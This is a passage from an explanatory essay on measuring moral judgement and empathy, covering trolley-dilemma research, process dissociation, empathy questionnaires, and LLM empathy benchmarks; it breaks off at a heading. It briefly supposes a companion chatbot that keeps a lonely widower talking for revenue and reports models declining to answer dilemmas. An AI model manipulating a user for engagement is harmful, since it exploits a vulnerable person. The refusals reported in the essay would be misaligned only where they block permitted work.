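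Some programs have something like a stake because their developers also want them to make money. Suppose the widower talks every evening to a companion chatbot that earns more the longer he stays. It could suggest that he join a bereavement group or keep him talking. If the company's revenue replaces u(self), *w* describes how much revenue the chatbot will give up for his benefit. A tester could estimate *w* by varying how much each option costs the company, but she would first have to decide how much money a less lonely evening is worth.

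## Whether emotion and reason can be separated in moral judgement

Seeamber and Badea suggest that thinking of people as having two systems, a fast emotional one and a slower logical one, could help engineers build machines that both reason and care. An engineer might hope to measure both systems in people and then choose a balance for the machine, but this only makes sense if emotion and reason contribute separately to moral judgement. Psychologists have studied whether they do since 2001, mostly by asking people to judge dilemmas about runaway trolleys. They treat emotion and reason as capacities of the person making the judgement, and some have tried to score each one separately.

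### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger, although either act kills one person and saves five.

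A Kantian might say that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track is only in the way. But suppose the side track loops back, so that the trolley would still kill the five unless the one person's body stopped it. Diverting the trolley now uses that person too, yet most people still approve. Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, proposed that the important difference is emotional, because the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets people more than the thought of hitting a switch.

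Greene's team ran two experiments, each with nine people, who judged 60 dilemmas while lying in a brain scanner. In the "personal" dilemmas, someone could seriously hurt a particular person or group by doing more than redirecting an existing threat, such as by pushing the stranger or stealing one person's organs to give to five others. "Impersonal" dilemmas included the switch case and whether to keep money from a lost wallet. The rest, such as whether to travel by bus or train, had nothing to do with morality.

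Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory, which holds information in mind. In the second experiment, people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, but there was no such gap for the other dilemmas. Greene took the delay as a sign that people who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

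This grew into the dual-process theory of moral judgement. According to the theory, automatic emotional responses drive "deontological" judgements, which reject a harmful act even when it would save more people, while controlled reasoning drives "utilitarian" judgements, which accept the harm for the greater benefit.

### Patients with frontal damage

A scan can show that emotion accompanies a moral judgement, but not that emotion causes the judgement. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) looked for a causal link by testing six patients with damage to the same brain region as Damasio's patient Elliot. Five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared the six patients with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

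Everyone judged 50 scenarios. The patients answered differently from the other groups only on the 13 personal dilemmas that divided ordinary people, such as whether to smother one's baby to save other people. On these, the odds that a patient approved of the harm were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If 20 per cent of healthy people approved of some act, that ratio would imply that about 54 per cent of patients did, whereas multiplying the percentage itself by 4.7 would give 94 per cent. Greene later overstated the result by writing that the patients made about five times more utilitarian judgements.

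The other eight personal scenarios had no such conflict. In one, every patient rejected abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. An independent group had rated these eight scenarios just as emotional as the 13 difficult ones. The patients could therefore condemn a horrible act without a normal emotional response, perhaps because they still knew the rule against it. Emotion seems to have mattered most when a rule against harm conflicted with saving more lives.

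*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the reverse pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed more emotional arousal. Both studies fit the idea that an emotional reaction to harm makes people more likely to reject it, although six patients is a very small group.

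### Is reasoning slower?

The evidence from response times has held up less well. *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) found that a few of Greene's scenarios had produced the whole effect. The harm in these scenarios had no good justification, so nearly everyone rejected it quickly, which made rejections look fast on average. Without those scenarios, people took no longer to approve the harm than to reject it. Greene accepted this in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), calling it "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work".

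His other evidence for the theory included an experiment in which people judged difficult dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones. It did not change how often they gave each answer, and later studies have mostly failed to find a reliable change. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people answering under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time, against 45.3 per cent for people who had to wait. The gap was not statistically significant and was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 44 papers with 14,003 participants and found a small shift in the predicted direction, which was also not statistically significant.

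Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then for a second after careful thought. If reasoning has to correct an emotional impulse, people who end up with a utilitarian answer should usually have started with a deontological one. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, report that people switched from a deontological to a utilitarian answer in only about 11 per cent of cases and gave utilitarian answers both times in about 74 per cent. Most people who finished with a utilitarian answer had therefore given it immediately, so wanting to save more lives may itself be an intuition.

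These results count against the idea that emotion is fast and reason slow. They are weaker evidence against the idea that two considerations compete, because both could come to mind quickly. Quinlan and Cohen describe experiments on mouse movements and keypresses that fit this alternative. The reasons for and against the harm seemed to be available at the same time, and people weighed them against each other.

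### What a utilitarian answer reflects

Genuine utilitarians care about everyone's welfare equally. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested whether people who give utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas do too. They found that such people tended to be more self-centred, to identify less with humanity as a whole and to be more lenient about clear moral wrongs. Utilitarian answers were not associated with impartial concern for others.

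The con artist who preyed on the widower might push the stranger off the bridge because he doesn't mind killing him. Someone else might be anguished about pushing the stranger but do it to save five other people. A test that counts utilitarian answers gives these two people the same score, so a developer who trained a machine to score higher on it might get one that is indifferent to the victim instead of one that is concerned for the five.

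The dilemmas have other problems. Quinlan and Cohen describe a study in which five professional philosophers judged that fewer than half of a widely used set offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. People may also behave differently when the victims are real. In another experiment, participants believed that five mice were about to receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless they pressed a button to send it to one mouse instead. Sixteen per cent let the shock go to the five, compared with 34 per cent of people who only read about the choice. Questionnaires about moral attitudes did not predict what people did with real mice.

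### Giving each tendency its own number

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, tried to measure the two inclinations separately with process dissociation, a technique from memory research that they used to compare two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act produces the best outcome overall, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill a whole village. In a congruent dilemma, a similar act does more harm than good, as when someone smothers the baby so that the village can sleep. Aversion to harm and concern for outcomes conflict in the first case, but both are reasons to reject the act in the second.

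The method assumes that a single tendency settles each answer. With probability *U*, concern for outcomes settles it, and the person rejects the harm only in the congruent dilemma. If it does not, aversion to harm settles the answer with probability *D*, and the person rejects the harm in both. If neither tendency settles it, the person accepts the harm in both. This gives

P(rejects harm, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

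P(rejects harm, incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *U*, and dividing the second line by 1 − *U* gives *D*:

*U* = P(harm rejected when it does not maximise welfare) − P(harm rejected when it does)

*D* = P(harm rejected when it does maximise welfare) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose Anna rejects harm in 80 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 50 per cent of incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her *D* is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. Ben also rejects harm in 50 per cent of incongruent dilemmas, but in every congruent one, so his *U* is 0.50 and his *D* is 1.00. A traditional test, which uses mainly incongruent dilemmas, would give Anna and Ben the same score, though Ben is more sensitive both to outcomes and to harm. This method measures the two tendencies separately, so a person can score high or low on both.

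Conway and Gawronski then tried to change one number without changing the other. When they gave people an extra mental task, *U* fell and *D* stayed the same. When they increased people's empathy by making the harm more vivid, *D* rose and *U* stayed the same. This is probably the best evidence that the two tendencies are separate, because the formulas don't guarantee either result. But the first result may not be reliable. Rehren combined the studies that allowed this kind of analysis, with 2,577 participants in total, and found that making it harder for people to think carefully had no significant effect.

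Process dissociation also helps to explain Kahane and colleagues' findings. In *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, Conway reports that people with more psychopathic and manipulative traits gave more utilitarian answers because their *D* was lower, not because their *U* was higher. On this account, the con artist would push the stranger because he has little aversion to harming him, and he need not care more than other people do about the five. *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good (2018)* uses the same technique to defend the link between utilitarian answers and concern for others. It also objects that Kahane and colleagues define utilitarian judgement differently.

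*D* has the stronger connection with empathy. Conway found that people with a higher *D* reported more empathic concern and were more inclined to take other people's perspectives. But a developer shouldn't treat *D* as a setting for empathy. A machine with a high *D* would refuse to push the stranger and let the five people die. If the experimenters had described those five deaths vividly instead, empathy might have made people more willing to sacrifice the stranger.

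*U* is the probability that concern for outcomes determines an answer. It is not a welfare weight, and it does not measure how many lives an act must save before someone would accept the harm.

Quinlan and Cohen object that the formulas presuppose what researchers want to prove. The formulas treat every answer as the result of one of two processes, neither of which makes mistakes. Someone who tries to save the most lives but miscounts would get a lower *U*, as if she cared less about outcomes. People might also decide in a third way, such as by asking what a courageous person would do, and the method would still divide their answers between *U* and *D*.

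### Norms, consequences and inaction

In all these dilemmas, rejecting the harm means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes getting involved could get a high *D* without being especially averse to harm. The later CNI model addresses this by adding dilemmas in which a moral norm, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient, requires action. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

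Suppose a group of people choose to act at these rates:

| | A norm forbids acting | A norm requires acting |
|---|---|---|
| Acting does more good than harm | 51% | 79% |
| Acting does more harm than good | 21% | 49% |

The consequences change the rate by 30 percentage points in each column, so *C* is 0.30. *N* is the difference between the two columns in the bottom row, divided by the share of answers that consequences have not settled: (0.49 − 0.21) / 0.70 = 0.40. Neither consequences nor norms settle the remaining 42 per cent of answers (0.70 × 0.60). The 21 per cent in the bottom left is half of that, so people act in half of those cases and *I* is 0.50.

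Process dissociation uses only the left-hand column, which gives a *U* of 0.30 and a *D* of 0.70. The CNI model attributes 0.40 of that *D* to respect for norms and the other 0.30 to cases where neither norms nor consequences led people to do nothing. *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making* likewise calculates *U* and *D* from only those dilemmas in a CNI test in which a norm forbids acting.

Researchers using the CNI model found that psychopaths were less sensitive to norms, less sensitive to consequences and more willing to act regardless of either, so calling them utilitarian would be misleading. But the test has too few dilemmas to measure one person reliably, so researchers use it to compare groups. Quinlan and Cohen add that the model still assumes each process works without error.

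### If emotions are judgements

Some philosophers deny that emotion and reason are separate. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) describes several theories of this kind. Robert Solomon thinks a man's anger is his judgement that someone has wronged him. Martha Nussbaum thinks emotions are judgements about what matters to a person's flourishing. If they are right, removing a mother's love and fear from her decision about her baby would also remove her judgement that the baby matters, so the result would not be a more rational version of the same decision.

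Appraisal theories in psychology are more moderate, but they also tie emotions to how people interpret events. On Richard Lazarus's theory, a person who sees someone suffering will probably feel guilt if she blames herself, anger if she blames the sufferer, and compassion if she blames nobody. A nurse who thinks a patient caused his own illness may therefore feel more compassion if she learns that he didn't. On this theory, people can't increase her compassion without changing her beliefs.

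Prégent also notes that Hume thought rationalists had mistaken calm passions for reason, because people hardly notice feeling them. The person who chooses to save five lives may therefore be moved by a calm concern for those people, and not by reasoning alone.

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues against separating emotion from reason because supposedly emotional brain regions, such as the amygdala, also contribute to attention and decision-making. Quinlan and Cohen make a related criticism of Greene's scans. The areas he linked to emotion belong to a network that is also active when people hold information in mind, and in one study its activity depended on how much detail they were holding, not on how emotional the information was.

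People can have emotions they disagree with, which is a problem for the stronger theories. Someone may be terrified of flying while sincerely believing it is safe, and someone on the footbridge may conclude that she ought to push the stranger but recoil from doing it. Solomon could reply that such people are making two conflicting judgements. Even if he is right, a researcher can still count how often people follow each one.

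In process dissociation, *U* and *D* describe how people's answers respond to consequences and to harm. The formulas do not identify *U* with reason or *D* with emotion. Dual-process theorists add that interpretation, and the evidence for it is mixed. A developer could therefore try to adjust a machine's responses to consequences and to harm without first settling whether emotions are judgements, but this would not necessarily adjust a balance between reason and emotion.

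### What the numbers could mean for language models

Process dissociation needs only yes-or-no answers, so a researcher could easily apply it to a language model. A model trained never to endorse harm would reject the harm in every dilemma of both kinds, so its *U* would be 0 and its *D* would be 1. It would appear to be strongly averse to harm and indifferent to consequences, though it might just have learned to refuse. Another model might accept harm exactly when it produces the best outcome. Its *U* would be 1, and its *D* would be undefined because the formula would divide 0 by 0.

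Refusals make it harder to apply the CNI model to language models. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models (2025)*, several language models at first declined to endorse any action, and the researchers pressed them to choose. A preference for inaction would raise the CNI model's *I* parameter, but declining to answer is different from choosing to do nothing, and none of the three parameters represents it.

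*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners? (2025)* sorted the reasons that models gave for their choices in trolley dilemmas. More capable models gave more deontological reasons when the two groups of potential victims were the same size, and more consequentialist reasons when one group was larger. This is sensible, since counting lives can't settle a choice between equal groups. A single score for the balance between deontological and consequentialist reasoning would therefore depend on which dilemmas the tester chose.

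*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment (2026)* compared how people and models changed their answers when researchers added details to a scenario. In one scenario, the choice was whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the researchers spelled out the consequences, people changed their preferences moderately, but some models reversed theirs completely. Models in the GPT-4 and Claude families also reversed completely when the researchers added a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety". Commercial models could therefore overreact to both consequences and emotional detail. This does not fit a single scale from reason to emotion.

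Models' decisions also don't clearly resemble either of the two kinds of thinking in dual-process theory. *Moral Safety in LLMs (2026)* compared models' decisions with two sets of human votes, one for System 1 (intuitive thinking) and one for System 2 (deliberate thinking). Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the System 1 votes 77 per cent of the time and with the System 2 votes 78 per cent of the time. This may be because the two sets of votes were similar, in which case the comparison could hardly show which kind of thinking the model's decisions resemble.

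In people, interpreting *U* and *D* depends on evidence from outside the formulas, such as the effect of vivid harm and the link between *D* and empathic concern. These findings may not hold for a program, but researchers could rerun the experiments on a model, for example by describing the victim more vividly and checking whether *D* rises while *U* stays the same. If so, *D* would be a reasonable summary of how that model responds to harm in those dilemmas and under those instructions. They would need to repeat the test after each update, and it would not show whether an emotion-like state had produced the response.

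## Whether tests measure empathy in people

Conway's link between *D* and empathic concern depends on self-reports of how much people care. Psychologists have used such reports for decades, along with tasks and brain scans, to measure empathy as a capacity of the agent. If none of these methods works well in people, there is no human standard to compare a machine with.

### Davis's four scales

Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, introduced a questionnaire now known as the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. People rate how well 28 statements describe them, from 0 to 4. Seven statements belong to each of four scales, so each scale runs from 0 to 28:

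- **Perspective-taking:** trying "to look at everybody's side of a disagreement" before deciding.
- **Empathic concern:** "I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person."
- **Personal distress:** "I tend to lose control during emergencies."
- **Fantasy:** "I really get involved with the feelings of the characters in a novel."

Perspective-taking is close to cognitive empathy, but none of the scales quite matches affective empathy. For example, someone who panics at a car crash scores high on personal distress even if the injured driver is calm.

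Davis found the four groups by looking for statements that the same person tended to answer similarly, and the same groups appeared among men and women. In a sample of more than 1,100 students, empathic concern had a correlation of about 0.3 with perspective-taking but almost none with personal distress. Students who scored higher on perspective-taking reported slightly less distress.

Davis therefore opposed adding the four scores into one total. Suppose the nurse who stays calm beside a panicking patient scores 22 for perspective-taking, 24 for concern, 4 for distress and 10 for fantasy. Suppose the train passenger who moves to another carriage to escape a stranger's agony scores 12, 10, 24 and 14, in the same order. Both total 60, although only the nurse is likely to help.

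### The Empathy Quotient

In *The Empathy Quotient*, Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright (2004) tried to sort their statements into those about cognitive empathy and those about affective empathy, but gave up because the two usually occur together. Their questionnaire has 40 scored statements worth up to 2 points each, for a maximum of 80. Someone who definitely agrees that "I can easily tell if someone else wants to enter a conversation" gets 2 points, and someone who slightly agrees gets 1. Men average about 42 and women about 47.

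Other statements earn points for disagreement. The scoring key in the Autism Research Centre's *Empathy Quotient (EQ) for Adults* (2024) gives no points for agreeing that "I am able to make decisions without being influenced by people's feelings." An administrator who felt sorry for Sheri but kept to the waiting list might lose 2 points. Bloom would call that ability a virtue, so he would not accept that a higher score is always better. People also lose points if they would tell the truth about a friend's bad haircut, though this seems to test tact more than empathy.

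Among 90 autistic adults, 81 per cent scored 30 or below, compared with 12 per cent of a matched group. Yet the autistic adults whom Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright interviewed typically felt bad when they learned that they had hurt someone. They had trouble noticing the hurt but cared about it, and a single total score cannot show that difference. A systematic review, *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, warns that researchers use empathy measures to characterise vulnerable groups before properly validating the measures.

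Scores on the Empathy Quotient correlate at 0.59 with a questionnaire about close friendships. This is weaker support than it looks, because the same people filled in both questionnaires. Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example was more convincing because it also drew on friends' ratings and sweating palms. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright admit that they measured people's beliefs about their own empathy, and suggest asking a partner or parent as well.

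### Guessing what someone is thinking

The empathic accuracy task, developed by the psychologist William Ickes, tests how well people guess someone else's thoughts and feelings, rather than asking for their opinions of themselves. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers film someone in conversation, then play the film back to them, stopping at intervals so that they can report what they were thinking or feeling. Other people watch the same film and guess at each stop. Judges then compare the guesses with the reports.

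Judges often give 0 points for a wrong guess, 1 for a similar one and 2 for one that is essentially right. Someone who earned 4 of the 20 possible points over ten stops would score 20 per cent, which is about what men averaged when guessing their partners' thoughts in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*.

In a second version, viewers move a slider to show how positive or negative they think the speaker feels from moment to moment. *Not As Good as You Think?* (Devlin, Zaki and colleagues, 2014) used films of people talking about events such as a parent's death or a dispute with a landlord. A viewer's score was the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's own. Viewers could therefore score well by following the ups and downs, even if they got the level wrong. If a speaker's ratings on the nine-point scale were 2, 4 and 3, a viewer who guessed 6, 8 and 7 would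 have a perfect correlation despite mistaking negative feelings for positive ones.

Hodges and colleagues know of one study that used both versions, and it found no correlation between scores on the two. Scores also depend on who is in the film. *The Influence of Affective Empathy and Autism Spectrum Traits on Empathic Accuracy* found that viewers read expressive speakers more accurately, but viewers' own affective empathy did not by itself significantly predict their accuracy.

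### Shared pain in the brain

Brain scans might seem to avoid these problems. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes an early study in which volunteers either felt a painful stimulus or saw a signal that someone else was feeling one. Two regions, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, became active in both cases. The areas that register sensations on the body responded only to the volunteers' own pain. Neuroscientists have since used activity in the shared regions as a measure of empathy, and Bloom's example of the football fans depends on a similar reading of brain scans.

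But even when the same brain region is active during one's own pain and other people's, different groups of its neurons could be responding. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* found that the detailed patterns of activity do differ. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* discusses another possibility, that the shared activity reflects arousal or unpleasant feeling in general.

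Recordings from single neurons are stronger evidence. In neurological patients, some neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex responded both when the patient received a painful stimulus and when the patient watched someone else receive it. However, these neurons might signal alarm rather than pain. If they do signal shared pain, they show affective empathy, but not whether the patient wants to help.

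### Self-ratings and performance

If questionnaires and tasks both measured cognitive empathy, people who rated themselves highly should do well on the tasks. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) tested this by combining 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-ratings accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variance in performance (a correlation of about 0.10).

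Variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. Using the questionnaire to guess each participant's score on a task would make the squared errors about 1 per cent smaller, on average, than guessing the mean every time. If the scores follow bell curves, about 53 of every 100 people who rate themselves above average will be above average on the task, compared with 50 if the questionnaire and task scores were unrelated.

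Random error in both tests lowers the correlation, but probably not by enough to explain this result. If real differences between people produced 75 per cent of the variance in questionnaire scores and 50 per cent in task scores, two tests of the same ability would still have a correlation of √(0.75 × 0.50), or about 0.61.

In *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022) found little evidence, across 2,376 people, that self-reported empathy is linked to performance on social cognition tasks. They suspected that earlier studies had obscured a stronger link by combining different kinds of empathy and different kinds of task, so they separated taking other people's perspectives from catching their emotions, and simple tasks from harder ones. The link remained weak, and how easily people recognised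 their own emotions predicted their performance better.

Tests may measure affective empathy better. In Utanğaç and Lander's study, affective empathy scores on the questionnaire and the photograph task had a correlation of 0.31. But the volunteers had to say how much they felt for the people in the photographs, so both measures relied on self-report.

Self-ratings and performance can even relate to the same trait in opposite ways. In Devlin and colleagues' study, people who generally felt more positive emotion rated themselves as more empathetic but were less accurate at following the feelings of the speaker whose parent had died.

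### Empathy scores and conduct

A test of empathy could still be useful if it predicted how people treat each other. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon and colleagues, 2014) combined 106 results from adults, including students and criminals, and found a surprisingly weak relation between empathy and aggression. *The Relation of Empathy and Defending in Bullying* (2015), a meta-analysis of 20 studies, found a stronger relation between empathy and standing up for victims of bullying.

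| Conduct | Correlation with empathy | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression overall | −0.11 | 1.2% |
| Verbal aggression | −0.20 | 4.0% |
| Physical aggression | −0.12 | 1.4% |
| Sexual aggression | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Defending victims of bullying | 0.33 | 10.9% |

A correlation of −0.11 is nearly useless for predicting which individuals will be violent, though small correlations can matter across a whole population. Vachon and colleagues note that the research relied on a few self-report questionnaires. These may miss the people who matter most, because if the lowest possible score means indifference, someone who ignores a crying child gets the same score as someone who enjoys the crying.

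Studies of offenders conflict on which kind of empathy is more impaired. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) combined 38 studies and found that offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than other people on cognitive empathy but only 0.19 lower on affective empathy. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen non-offender would score higher on cognitive empathy than a randomly chosen offender about 62 per cent of the time. *Social cognition in aggressive offenders* found the reverse, with impaired empathy but a normal ability to work out what others were thinking.

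The accuracy task appears to have a better record. Hodges and colleagues found 14 papers that compared accuracy with some kind of helpful or harmful behaviour, and in 13 of them more accurate people behaved better. However, the link often held only for one sex or one part of a questionnaire. Researchers have also tended to study couples, carers and counsellors, who already have reasons to use what they learn kindly, and do not seem to have studied people who might exploit it, such as con artists.

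### Why the measures disagree

One explanation is that questionnaires measure what people usually do, while tasks measure what they can do when asked. A man who reads faces well in a laboratory but never looks up from his phone at dinner could accurately score high on the task and low on the questionnaire. This can't be the whole explanation, because Murphy and Lilienfeld found that people's ratings of their own *ability* predicted their task scores no better. Many people seem to be poor judges of how well they read others. Sunahara and colleagues suggest that people answer general questions about themselves from fixed beliefs rather than memories of particular occasions.

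Motive and situation also affect how well people read others. Hodges and colleagues describe a study in which people were better at reading those they found attractive. In another, partners discussed how attractive they found other people, and those who felt threatened by this were worse at reading their partners' thoughts. Hodges and colleagues compare empathic accuracy to memorising phone numbers. Some people are better at it than others, but whether someone tries may matter more. They think the evidence that accuracy is a stable trait is fairly weak. If they are right, a single testing session cannot give a person a lasting score.

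Individual scales may still be useful. A doctor can measure blood pressure and eyesight accurately, but adding the two readings would produce a meaningless number. Davis can argue that low correlations between his scales are to be expected if they measure different things. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright are right that the components of empathy often occur together, but they may still need to be measured separately.

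Each scale still needs its own evidence. *Item Response Model Investigation of the (German) Interpersonal Reactivity Index Empathy Questionnaire* tested whether adding up the answers within each scale gave a fair measure of a single trait. Only empathic concern passed. Perspective-taking and fantasy each split into two parts, and personal distress did not fit at all. Empathic concern, which measures how much people say they care, is therefore probably the safest of the four scales to use.

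### Giving the tests to a machine

Developers who borrow these tests also inherit their problems. For example, *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites Davis's questionnaire as a precedent for dividing empathy into several dimensions in its tests of chatbots.

It is odd to give a language model a self-report questionnaire about experiences it has never had. Statements in the Empathy Quotient cover enjoying cutting up worms as a child and being late to meet a friend. A model can still produce plausible answers, but these could be consistent without being informative, like Poldrack's test that always records the same number. Andric's models rated their own altruism, and their ratings did not predict their choices well. Training a model to score higher on the Empathy Quotient would also train it to lie about whether it likes someone's haircut.

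Brain measures of empathy are also hard to apply to language models, because they compare a person's response to someone else's pain with the response to their own, and nobody has established that a language model can feel pain.

The empathic accuracy task is a better fit. A model can read a transcript and guess what the speaker was thinking, and researchers can check its guesses against the speaker's own report. Hodges and colleagues note that people rely more on a speaker's words than on body language in this task, so a transcript may keep most of the useful information. But people and models would need to judge the same speakers, since some speakers are much easier to read than others. Outscoring people might also show little about a model's ability if people get only a fifth of the available points.

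The tester also tells whoever takes the task to pay attention to someone's thoughts. A model could guess those thoughts well when asked to, yet miss the widower's loneliness when he asks only about train times.

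## What empathy scores for language models measure

Most empathy scores for language models are ratings of a model's replies, given by a person or another language model. They measure how empathetic a reply seems to the judge, not whether the model has worked out what someone thinks or feels.

### Scoring one reply

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) introduced EPITOME, an influential marking scheme. Its designers worked with clinical psychologists and divided the empathy a message expresses into three parts. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations show an understanding of the other person's feelings or experiences. Explorations ask about feelings and experiences that the person has not mentioned. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) explains that a message gets 0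 for each part it does not communicate, 1 for each part it communicates weakly and 2 for each part it communicates strongly.

Suppose a widower writes on a forum that his wife died in March and that the evenings are hard. Someone replies, "Everything will be fine. You must feel so lonely when it gets dark. What happened?"

| Part of the reply | What it counts as | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
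| "Everything will be fine." | Emotional reaction | 1 | Hints at concern without naming a feeling |
| "You must feel so lonely when it gets dark." | Interpretation | 2 | Names a feeling he had not mentioned |
| "What happened?" | Exploration | 1 | Could follow almost any message |

EPITOME grades expressed empathy, so a writer could get full marks by opening with "I feel so sad for you" and ending with "Is it the quiet that gets to you?" A con artist who is good at expressing empathy could get the same score.

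The marks also don't show whether the person wanted empathy. Someone who asks whether to take a tablet with food may need one factual sentence, which would score 0 on all three parts. People can also disagree about whether a question calls for empathy. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, had two people read 1,296 questions from patients and decide whether each one called for an emotional reaction or an interpretation. The two readers agreed about emotional reactions on 76 per cent of the questions and about interpretations on 69 per cent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.52 and 0.40.

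Software that predicts EPITOME marks may make this worse. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* cites a finding that such models tend to ignore what the person seeking help wrote. Such a program might give "You must feel so lonely" a high mark even as an answer to the question about the tablet.

### Three benchmarks from 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. The benchmark *HEART* (2026) uses 300 conversations in which someone seeks emotional support, including 20 in which that person resists being comforted. Three people and 16 language models each wrote the next message in every conversation. Judges then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them.

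The human judges chose the reply that continued the conversation more naturally and empathetically. The AI judges, which were models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed a marking scheme that covered whether a reply sounded human, acknowledged the person's feelings, picked up on specific details, moved the conversation forward and stayed within a supporter's role.

Human judges compared replies written by models and people. They preferred the model's reply in 46.8 per cent of cases and the person's in 35.8 per cent, and the rest were ties. Eight of the 16 models ranked above the best human writer, although people were better at naming tension and changing their tone when someone resisted. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, followed by Polaris 4.0 from Hippocratic AI, the company behind the chatbot Linda. Hippocratic's researchers helped to create the benchmark, so an independent replication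 would be useful.

The AI judges agreed with human judges on 78.7 per cent of comparisons, almost as often as human judges agreed with each other (79.5 per cent). Judges picking at random between two replies would agree about half the time. In emotionally ambiguous cases, where the human judges had no clear consensus, agreement between people and AI fell to 61.3 per cent. When the AI and human judges disagreed, the AI judges were more likely to prefer warm replies that could fit any conversation, such as "That sounds really tough."

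The AI judges agreed with each other 85.9 per cent of the time, more often than they agreed with people. They may share preferences that people don't have, and averaging the results from several AI judges wouldn't remove those preferences.

Written replies also leave out tone of voice. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept speech as input, using 1,885 pairs of a recording and a written description of the situation. Some items put the same recording in different situations, so "Then just give him some money" could be about a struggling relative or a political candidate. Other items keep the words and the situation the same but change the speaker's tone, for example from neutral to angry.

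Luo and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade how much each model adapted its replies, on a scale from 1 to 6. OpenAI's speech model scored 4.85 and 4.38 on the two sets of items where the situation changed, but only 2.17 where the tone changed, so it responded much more to what people said than to how they said it. An older model, Qwen-Audio, scored highest on tone, at 4.63, but mainly because it analysed the recordings instead of replying to the speaker. Someone who says angrily that couples sometimes need to quarrel probably doesn't want an analysis of their tone.

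Luo and colleagues also asked whether models could judge how supportive a spoken reply sounds. OpenAI's model matched human judges 88.7 per cent of the time under a generous rule. Judges rated replies as good, fair or poor, and two judges counted as matching even if one rated two replies equally and the other put them one grade apart. Two judges grading at random would match about 63 per cent of the time by this rule. Luo and colleagues conclude that AI judges are still unreliable on finer details of emotional tone.

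*EMPA* scores whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues argue that grading replies one at a time rewards strong emotional language even when it doesn't help. For example, a man who wants someone to understand why he quit his job may get five sympathetic replies and become more irritated with each.

In *EMPA*, the model under test talks to a simulated user with a personality, memories and some initial resistance to help. The user may need a mix of understanding, comfort and encouragement to act. A second program steers the conversation, and a third collects evidence of how each reply affects the user. A fixed rule turns that evidence into a score, based on whether the replies move the user towards what he needs, how far in total, and how steadily.

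This would catch the failure with the man who quit his job, as long as the simulated user reacts as he would. Zhang and colleagues based their scenarios on real conversations, and when they checked 200 of the passages a model had selected, 91 per cent were accurate. That is good evidence about the source material, but it doesn't show that real people would feel better after a high-scoring conversation.

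### Chatbots against clinicians and crisis volunteers

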